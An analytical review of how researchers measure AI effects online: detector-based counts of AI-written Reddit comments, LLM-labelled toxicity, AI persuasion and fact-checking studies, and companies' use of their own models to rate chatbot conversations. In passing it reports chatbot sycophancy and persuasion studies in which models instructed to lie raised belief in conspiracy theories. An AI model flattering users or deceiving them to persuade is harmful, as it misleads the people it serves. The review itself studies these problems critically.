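The paper's revised version defines AI-assisted comments as the 30 percent with the lowest scores, so the size of this group doesn't measure how many comments AI wrote. Under that definition, the openly posted ChatGPT comment probably counts as human. The January 2026 version instead describes the cut-off as a score of 30 percent, which would classify more than half of all comments as AI-generated. The researchers found that low-scoring comments were also longer and more predictable and had more passive verbs, but a detector that mistook formal human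 writing for AI would produce the same pattern.

Other research suggests that AI wrote far less of the forum. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found that machine-written text on r/politics peaked at 1.28 percent of comments in September 2023, several months after the period Wang and colleagues studied. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector on Reddit and found only a slight rise in AI-written text after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, that detector marked about 1.3 percent of text as AI-written, below its known rate of false alarms.

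La Cava and colleagues counted only text that their detector marked as machine-written with very high confidence, so they probably missed some. They also left out comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) because detectors are less reliable on short text, and the average comment in the r/politics study has only 34 words. The true share of AI-assisted comments could therefore be well above 1.28 percent. But even if it were 6 percent and the detector caught every one, four out of five comments in the AI-assisted group would be written by humans.

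#### Random errors and systematic ones

The study's proposed mechanism depends on this classification. Replies in the AI-assisted group moved further towards the slant of the post they answered than those in the human group. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what they are shown.

Random classification errors are unlikely to produce such a pattern, because they would make the two groups more alike, but errors that depend on the text could. If the detector tends to mark long, formal replies as AI-written, the AI-assisted group will contain more replies long enough to repeat a phrase from the original post. A long reply to a post about gas prices will probably mention gas prices, whether or not the writer agrees with the post. The phrase count would record this as a move towards the post's conservative slant. Long human replies could then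 look sycophantic even if no one had used a chatbot.

Researchers could check for this by comparing replies of the same length on the same topic. They could also run the analysis on replies from 2021. If the 2021 replies that the detector marks as AI-written also echo the original post, ChatGPT can't be the reason.

#### Measuring AI use without labelling each comment

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the average detector score for each type of community, rather than deciding which individual posts were AI-written, and measured how much it had changed relative to the hobby communities. If a detector always scores one community's writing too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when they subtract the earlier average from the later one.

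They scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no extra rise for comments, but that result is less certain because one of their two detectors could not reliably tell AI-written comments from human ones. They also excluded text shorter than 200 characters, which would rule out more than half of the comments on r/politics.

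This method removes only errors that stay constant. For example, detectors are more likely to mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, so an influx of such users would look like a rise in AI use. The method also measures AI use in a community as a whole, so it can't show whether AI-assisted replies are more sycophantic than human ones.

#### People who can recognize AI writing

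Some people can recognize AI writing very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether articles were written by AI. Half of the 300 articles were written by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article, although they had no training or feedback. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing judged a first set of 60 articles and did little better than chance, though they were confident in their answers.

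The majority vote mattered because individual experts could fail badly. When a model was instructed to make its articles sound human, one of the five experts caught none of them, while the other four caught at least 87 percent. Two widely used open detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 23 and 7 percent of the same articles.

Researchers could hire people like these to check a random sample of Reddit comments. Mixing in comments from 2021 would show how often the readers mistake human writing for AI. But Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and their articles gave readers far more text to judge than the median r/politics comment, which has 21 words. This method would be most useful for longer comments, and even good readers may not notice when someone has used a chatbot to soften a single sentence.

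### Could polite AI wording explain the fall?

AI assistance could lower toxicity scores by removing insults from comments or by rewording them so politely that Detoxify misses them. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments conveyed more warmth than human ones, so some such effect is plausible.

A small share of such comments could produce the measured fall in toxicity. If AI help lowered the toxicity scores of about 1 percent of comments from average to zero, the forum's average would fall by 0.0017, the drop that Wang and colleagues found among conservative-leaning users. The fall in hostility is harder to explain this way. If AI had changed only 1 percent of comments, their hostility scores would have had to drop by about 0.4 each, or more than three standard deviations.

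Wang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by looking only at comments that the detector had classed as human. Toxicity and hostility fell by similar amounts in these comments, and they conclude that people themselves had begun to write more politely. But a detector that sorted comments at random would give the same result, because its human group would contain the same mix as the whole forum. The similar fall is therefore weak evidence unless the detector can tell AI-assisted comments from human ones, and its scores suggest that it can't. The researchers also compared these comments with those from autumn 2022 without subtracting the previous year's change, so this check doesn't remove the effect of the election campaign either.

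The finding about human comments could still be right, since AI may have written too little of the forum's text to affect the average much. But then it is less clear that ChatGPT caused the change.

### Hostility towards AI and its critics

AI has also become a subject of online conflict. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to label them. They compared 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI with four communities for general discussion of AI. The model labelled 30.0 percent of posts in the first group as toxic and 4.4 percent in the second. These figures cover about a third of the collected posts, because the researchers excluded deleted posts and those with little or no text. They also ignored images, so the results omit insults that appear only in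 memes.

The researchers chose GPT-5.4-mini after testing eight language models on 766 posts labelled by three people, who marked 112 of them as toxic. GPT-5.4-mini caught 79 percent of the toxic posts, and 73 percent of the posts it flagged were ones the people had also marked as toxic. GPT-5-mini caught 98 percent, but half of the posts it flagged had not been marked as toxic. GLM-4-32B, from the Chinese company Z.ai, caught only 38 percent. Depending on the model, about 8 to 29 percent of the posts would count as toxic, compared with 15 percent by the human labels.

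Because the researchers used the same 766 posts to choose the best model and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is probably slightly too high. A more important question is whether the model made different errors in the two groups of communities. The paper's counts allow a comparison:

| Human-labelled sample | Communities devoted to the conflict | General AI communities |
|---|---|---|
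| Posts | 382 | 384 |
| Toxic by human label | 105 (27.5%) | 7 (1.8%) |
| Toxic posts the model caught | 83 of 105 | 5 of 7 |
| Harmless posts it marked as toxic | 25 of 277 (9.0%) | 7 of 377 (1.9%) |

The model was much more likely to mark a harmless post as toxic in the communities devoted to the conflict. This is differential error, but it doesn't create the main finding. In those communities the model wrongly flagged about as many posts as it missed, while in the general communities it overestimated toxicity. The gap in toxicity between the two groups is therefore wider by the human labels than by the model's. Its exact size is uncertain because the estimate for the general communities rests on only seven toxic posts.

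The study also comes close to circular measurement, because an AI model judged attacks on AI. The model's errors varied with the target of a post but didn't consistently protect AI. Of the 24 toxic posts it missed, 9 expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often by calling it "slop", and 10 used sarcasm or mild derision against people. Of its 32 false alarms, 13 were strongly worded criticisms of AI products or companies. A study that used these labels could understate contempt for AI-generated content and overstate abuse of AI companies. Zhang and colleagues report these counts but not the error rate for each target, so readers can't tell how large either bias is.

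The model was less reliable at identifying whom a post attacked. It chose a different target from the human labellers in 30 of the 88 posts that both considered toxic. It confused supporters of AI with opponents in only five of these posts, and most of the other disagreements involved the vaguer categories. The labels are therefore better evidence for broad findings, such as 67 percent of toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacking AI's opponents, than for small differences between categories.

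Trends over time need more caution. In the communities devoted to the conflict, measured toxicity rose from 24.3 percent in 2023 to 30.3 percent in 2024 and then stayed fairly stable. Over the same period, insults such as "slop" and "clanker", a derogatory name for AI systems, became more popular. If the model often misses contempt expressed in these newer terms, the stable rate could hide a continuing rise. Testing this would require separate error rates for each year, and 112 toxic posts over three and a half years are too few to estimate them.

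## Does persuasive AI spread misinformation, and who checks?

A chatbot that argues about politics makes factual claims, and some of them are false. Professional fact-checkers would take far too long to check the claims in thousands of conversations, so researchers use AI for the checking as well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study in which 19 language models tried to change the opinions of UK adults on 707 political issues. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of individuals at 42,357.

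One study found that models could change people's opinions, and that making a model more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. The study measured persuasion through people's own survey answers and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge accuracy.

### People supplied the opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the accuracy scores

Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued for a position or to chat about something like cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, so it doesn't depend on any model's labels. It was 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 8.6 points for the August 2024 version. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment,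 more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained.

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of claims did. The measurement is partly circular because the persuading models included two versions of GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models.

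The table shows how three changes to the persuading model affected both outcomes.

| Change | Effect on opinions | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Having a specially trained GPT-4o choose the most persuasive of several replies by Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
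| Training Llama on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

Models were most persuasive when prompted to give many facts and evidence. With that prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The checker rated 62 percent of those claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

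Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the combinations of model, prompt and training they expected to be most persuasive. Conversations using these combinations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them rated inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. If the share had stayed at 16 percent, there would still have been between three and four. Much of the increase therefore comes from the larger number of claims, and that part doesn't depend on whether the checker treated different models equally.

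The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than the others. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of pushing a model to produce many facts, though errors in the accuracy scores could hide a small effect.

The survey asked participants for their opinions on policies but didn't test whether they came to believe particular false claims or passed them on. The study is therefore evidence about how many false claims persuasive models make, and only indirectly about how far misinformation spreads.

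### The human check covered one version of one model

To test the checker, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers, who scored the claims in 198 messages. The average of their scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's scores. In the supplement's breakdown for these messages, the model's scores correlated with each fact-checker's (0.69 and 0.84) at least as strongly as the two fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other (0.67).

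The researchers chose messages to cover a wide range of accuracy scores. This was sensible, because a random sample would have contained few very inaccurate messages, but it also raises the correlation. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. If the standard deviation for ordinary messages were 15 and the checker's errors were as large as before, the correlation would be about 0.63 instead of 0.84. The checker would be no worse, but the correlation would be lower because the scores would vary less.

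A larger problem is that all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study mainly compares models, and a correlation within one model's messages can't show whether the checker is equally strict with the others. If the checker took 10 points off every claim by the newer GPT-4o, its scores for that model's messages would correlate just as well with the human scores, but the model would look less accurate than it was.

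A made-up example shows how this could produce roughly the 12.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Suppose 85 percent of each version's claims are true, and the checker wrongly accepts 30 percent of the false ones. Suppose also that it accepts 95 percent of the older version's true claims but only 80 percent of the newer version's, perhaps because the newer one quotes obscure statistics that a web search can't confirm.

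- Older version: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 85.3 percent rated accurate.
- Newer version: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 72.5 percent rated accurate.

The measured gap is almost 13 points, although both versions are equally accurate. The checker could also understate the gap if it made some of the same factual errors as the newer version, because it would then accept more of that version's false claims. The errors of older fake-news detectors similarly depended on who had written the text.

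There are reasons to think the reported gap is at least partly real. The checker gave low scores to GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, so simple favouritism towards OpenAI would have hidden the gap. Web search also gave the checker evidence from outside its training, and such evidence greatly reduced shared mistakes in Zhou and Lin's test on false statements. The choice of 50 as the cut-off doesn't explain the gap, because the results were much the same with average scores.

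GPT-4.5's accuracy scores suggest caution, because they rose between the second and third experiments. The share of its claims that the checker rated as accurate went from 56 to 72 percent under the fact-heavy prompt, and from 70 to 82 percent under other prompts. Both experiments used the same set of issues, and both had enough conversations to make chance an unlikely explanation. GPT-4.5 or the checker may have changed between the experiments. Such a change can't by itself explain the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers compared within one experiment. But accuracy scores for a model with the same name can differ between experiments by as much as that gap.

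The researchers also prompted one Llama model to use made-up information. The share of its claims rated accurate was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with the ordinary fact-heavy prompt. Llama may have mostly not followed the instruction, or the checker may have missed many of the fabrications. Human fact-checkers could test both explanations by reading a sample of those conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues published the study in *Science*. In the accepted manuscript and its supplement, the human check of accuracy still covers the same 198 messages. The limitations they list are the sample of participants, the way AI carried out some persuasion strategies, and the possibility that making models larger now brings smaller gains. They don't mention that the checker might treat some models differently from others.

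The finding about accuracy has no second measure comparable to the one the supplement provides for another finding, that models persuade by giving people more information. There, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's count of claims with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and found a similar pattern. People who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something, but the ratings have different weaknesses from the model's count.

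#### What checking every model would add

Human fact-checkers could test the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o directly. Researchers would randomly select 200 conversations with each version, take one claim from each conversation, and hide from the fact-checkers which version made it. If the fact-checkers also found a gap of 12.5 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 20 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

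The same sample would show whether the checker's sensitivity and specificity differ between the versions. The estimate for false claims would be rough, because by the model's scores only about 25 of the older version's 200 claims and 50 of the newer version's would be false. Researchers could improve this estimate by adding low-scoring claims, provided they recorded how they chose them.

Covering all 19 models this way would mean checking 3,800 claims. The original 198 messages averaged about five claims each, so each fact-checker had already scored roughly 1,000. Checking every model would be expensive, but not out of proportion to a study with more than 40,000 paid participants. Checking only the models in the main comparisons would cost much less.

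### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can avoid scoring every claim by choosing a falsehood in advance and measuring whether people come to believe it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

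Models could raise belief in the conspiracy theories as well as lower it. This is more direct evidence that AI can mislead people than a count of false claims, because the outcome measured is belief itself. However, telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts. The chatbot's arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while its arguments for one had little effect. This suggests that people may not readily pass on what a chatbot has led them to believe, although a mock post has no real audience. The method works only for claims whose truth is settled beforehand. It can't measure how often a chatbot makes new false claims in ordinary use.

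Survey answers have a further weakness. Someone who has just spent several minutes hearing arguments for a policy may guess what the study is about and give the answer that seems to be wanted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting where people had less reason to do this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

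- One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- A third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make users sit through a political argument.

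That conclusion also applies to the 12-point effects in the Hackenburg study, whose participants were paid to have a political conversation. Some of the difference between 1 and 21 points could come from people giving the expected answer after an obvious attempt to persuade them, but a real conversation about one subject should also persuade more than occasional remarks. The experiment covered one economic policy, so the effect might differ for a subject that people discuss with chatbots more often. It measured opinion, so it can't show whether the chatbot's arguments were true.

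Donations are harder to fake than survey answers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Researchers can add up donations without needing a person or a model to interpret anything. The paper also provides separate evidence for the earlier finding about information, because after coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. But donations measure accuracy no better than survey answers do, because true and false appeals can both raise money.

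### X users rate AI-written fact-checks

AI can also correct misinformation, and the social media platform X provides a large test of how well it does so, with people as the judges. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since 2025, X has also let developers submit notes written by AI, which are labelled as such.

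Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these AI writers and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, coding "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

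X's own decisions appear to favour human writers instead. It publicly showed 18.0 percent of the human notes and 13.1 percent of the AI notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, even if those ratings are good.

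To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. By these scores, X would have shown 2.4 percent of the AI notes and 1.9 percent of the human ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So few notes of either kind would have qualified because the recalculation used only 13,721 ratings.

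The ratings are good evidence that many X users found the AI notes helpful, and no language model produced them. They are weaker evidence that the notes were accurate. Raters choose to join the programme and choose which notes to rate, so they don't represent X's users or the public. They could also see which notes AI had written, and may have judged those more kindly or more harshly. Raters said the AI notes were more neutral and cited better sources, but such notes can still be wrong.

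Community Notes raters may also get their views from AI. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in news headlines before and after checking them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot's answers changed people's trust in the headlines even when the answers were wrong or inconclusive. If raters consult a chatbot before voting, its mistakes could affect their ratings, and raters with very different politics could make the same mistake.

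According to Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts now write between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that the public sees each day. Researchers who use visible notes as reference labels for misinformation should therefore record which ones AI wrote. Most notes never become visible, so the absence of a visible note isn't evidence that a post is true.

### Grok and professional fact-checkers

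Many X users skip Community Notes and ask a chatbot. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 requests to fact-check posts that people sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. For 100 of these posts, they compared the chatbots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers.

Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0 percent of the time, so 64 percent is a fairer standard for Grok than 100 percent. Grok fell about 10 points short of that standard, a statistically significant difference. Some posts mix true and false claims, and careful people can rate them differently, so Grok's disagreement with the fact-checkers on about 45 percent of requests doesn't mean it gave false answers to all of them.

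The sample of 100 posts is also small. If each post contributed a single comparison, an agreement rate of 54.5 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Users had asked a chatbot to check these posts, so the figure doesn't apply to posts in general.

When Renault and colleagues used versions of Grok through its API, agreement with the fact-checkers was higher, and no longer significantly different from agreement among the fact-checkers. Researchers who test a model through its API may therefore get a better result than the platform's users do. They could also get a worse one if a company improved its public chatbot but not the API version. To measure the quality of the fact-checks that people see, researchers need to save the public replies.

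The two chatbots gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both had checked, and for 13.6 percent one called the post true and the other called it false. Yet both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same pattern. This makes the direction of the difference more credible than the chatbots' agreement alone would, since the two chatbots could share a political bias. The size of the difference could still be wrong if the chatbots' error rates differ between the two parties' posts.

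A larger set of human ratings would allow more detailed comparisons. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that Stanford researchers tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. Archives like this are useful because people have already rated the claims. However, PolitiFact's verdicts are public, and a model that remembers them or finds them through a web search may still be unable to judge a claim that nobody has checked, such as one a chatbot makes in a private conversation.

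False answers from Grok do more harm if many people read them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and found that its replies usually reached small audiences. They also reported that 17.8 percent of requests asked Grok to verify something. That percentage is based on labels by Google's Gemma 3. Two research assistants checked the labels on 500 requests, and Gemma's average balanced accuracy, the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.77.

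Most of the requests were not in English, and the assistants read Gemma 3's translations of those. Gemma 3 had also labeled the requests, so if it misread one, it could mislabel it and then translate it in a way that made the label look right. Having speakers of the original languages label some of the requests would avoid this. The size of Grok's audience doesn't depend on Gemma 3's labels, so it is the more secure of the two findings.

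## Can a company's model judge the effects of its own products?

Anyone can read the fact-checks that Grok posts on X, but most chatbot conversations are private, and only the company that runs the chatbot holds them. Researchers studying how ordinary chatbot use affects people therefore often depend on that company, which may use its own model to label the conversations.

Besides privacy and the volume of text, *Clio* cites the strain on reviewers of reading distressing conversations all day as a reason to automate this work. The paper also acknowledges that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data, even when the public would benefit, because rivals could use the data to learn about those companies' customers.

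### How Clio summarizes private conversations

Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing them, works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and describes features of it, such as the topic or the task the user set.
2. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar embeddings.
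3. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary for the group.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

According to Anthropic's announcement of *Clio*, analysts normally see only the groups. Claude has instructions to leave private details out of its descriptions and summaries. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude then removes any group that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

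These protections also limit what Clio can find. It is poor at detecting rare behaviour, can't prove that a behaviour is absent, and can't track what users do after a conversation ends. Its developers describe the results as preliminary and recommend further validation before anyone bases a decision on them.

Anthropic has also tested its safety classifiers against Claude's judgement. A Claude model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and the developers treated those scores as the "ground truth". Claude's scores and the classifiers' results had a correlation of 0.71, but this compares averages for groups of conversations. Averaging smooths out errors on individual conversations, so the correlation may overstate how often Claude and the classifiers agreed about a particular conversation.

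The disagreements between Claude's scores and the safety classifiers were still useful because they exposed mistakes that people can recognize without trusting those scores. The classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and had often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it. However, the comparison could not reveal harmful conversations that both systems had missed.

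### Claude's ratings of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew their conversations at random from one week in December 2025. The filtering model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed on 110,233 of them, and Opus 4.5 rated those as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Distorted values:** a user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
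- **Distorted actions:** a user hands important personal decisions to Claude, or sends messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom reveals a user's real values or what happened next. Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them.

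To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three risks and four related factors such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus matched this person's rating exactly in 74 percent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 percent. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because an annotator that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rating a moderate case as severe also counts as within one level, although it adds a false case to the severe total.

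The 50 conversations were all in English, and users had rated each one with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe. This was sensible, because 50 random conversations would probably have contained no severe cases. But the sample doesn't represent ordinary use, so it reveals little about how often Opus raises a false alarm among the harmless conversations that make up most of Claude's use.

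### Why rare cases need so many checks

When a category is rare, even a very accurate annotator can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is severe and the annotator catches all of them. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations at three false-positive rates (the share of non-severe conversations that the annotator marks as severe).

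| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the annotator labels 99.9 percent of conversations correctly but reports twice as many severe cases as there are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

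Ruling out such a low error rate takes many checks. If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent checks of harmless conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with no false alarms, which is roughly 3 / n. With 350 checks, that is about 0.9 percent. If the true rate of harmful conversations were one in 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent would produce about nine false flags for every true one. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 checks with no false alarms.

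The Claude study used only 50 conversations per scale, some of them chosen because they looked severe, so its 350 ratings aren't 350 independent checks of one risk. Even if all 50 conversations on a scale had been harmless and Opus had raised no false alarms, that would have ruled out only false-alarm rates above about 6 percent.

In the study's main result, Opus rated 0.076 percent of all the conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so at most that share were false positives. But false positives could still make up a large share of the flags. Opus flagged 1,140 conversations, about 1 percent of those Haiku passed on to it. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5 percent of the conversations from Haiku as severe, about half of the flags would be false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that Haiku's filtering may have reduced false positives, but they did not test this.

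The study contains one clear example of false positives. Opus was supposed to identify users who treated Claude as an authority over them. Among 539 conversations in groups rated moderate or severe for this, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as a servant. The researchers noticed the mistake because Claude's summaries described these conversations accurately, and they might have missed it if the summaries had repeated it.

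Missed cases could undermine the conclusion that severe cases are rare, but false positives don't, because they make such cases look more common. In a separate test, Haiku filtered out about 12 percent of the conversations that the full Claude ratings marked as moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks. If Haiku missed the same share of severe cases in the main study, Opus recognized 85 percent of the rest, and there were no false positives, the true rate of severe cases for distorted beliefs would be just over one in 1,000, which is still rare.

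Shared factual errors are harder to account for. The rating instructions tell Opus to use its best judgement of expert consensus, without researching every claim. If Claude tells a user something false that Opus also treats as true, Opus probably won't flag it. The human labeller could catch the error only if that conversation was among their 50 and they knew the claim was false.

Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as "high-precision estimates". They also caution that the rates may not apply to other companies' chatbots, and that looking at one conversation at a time can't show how a user changes across conversations.

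#### The rise after May 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share rated moderate or severe rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers used the same rating system throughout, so changing rating standards are unlikely to explain the rise.

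The people giving feedback may have changed, however. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have submitted fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. People may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

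Opus 4.5 may also make different errors on earlier and later conversations. Newer Claude models wrote more of the later ones, and Opus 4.5 may judge their style more harshly or more leniently than that of older models. The validation did not compare periods. Anthropic could do so without opening more private conversations to human readers, because the 50 conversations its labeller read came from the same feedback data. A few hundred human labels of conversations from before and after May 2025 would help show whether the rise is real.

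User feedback provides some independent evidence about the labels. Users gave fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which Opus found signs that they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. These signs often included regret, so the lower approval suggests that Opus had recognized something real. But users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations rated moderate or severe for the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, so approval is a poor test of whether a conversation was good for the user.

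### OpenAI's estimate of political bias in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers. OpenAI first had it grade four of its own models, including GPT-5 thinking itself, on about 500 prompts, and then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT responses.

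The grader checked responses for five kinds of bias: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's charged language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI wrote reference responses to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and used them to check the scores while refining the grader's instructions. This check can show whether GPT-5 applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether people with different politics would accept it. OpenAI does not report the grader's rate of agreement with human graders, its error rates, or the size of the sample of real responses. It also does not report any regrading by a competitor's model, a check Anthropic used in its test of even-handedness.

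The estimate is also a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. If one in 1,000 were political, it would be 10 percent. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but it doesn't give the share of responses that are political, so readers can't work out how often ChatGPT gives a biased answer to a political question.

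What counts as "signs of political bias" is also unclear. The grader scored responses from 0 to 1, and even OpenAI's reference responses did not score zero, so the estimate for real responses presumably depends on a cut-off that OpenAI doesn't state.

As in the Claude study, false alarms could only make the estimate too high, while missed cases could make it too low. GPT-5 would be especially likely to miss a slant that OpenAI's models treat as neutral. Even if it missed nine biased responses in ten, the true rate would still be below 0.1 percent of all responses. But if one response in 100 were political, up to a tenth of political answers could still be biased.

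OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) explains that a July 2025 executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, and that companies did not know how to show they complied. This interest makes the missing details more important, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### Google's Gemini and complaints about AI on Reddit

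Companies can also study their products' effects through public posts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at every stage of a study of 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model found 575,000 posts about harms from AI, summarized them, created 12 categories of harm and assigned posts to them. Four of the five researchers work at Google, and the fifth did the research there as a student.

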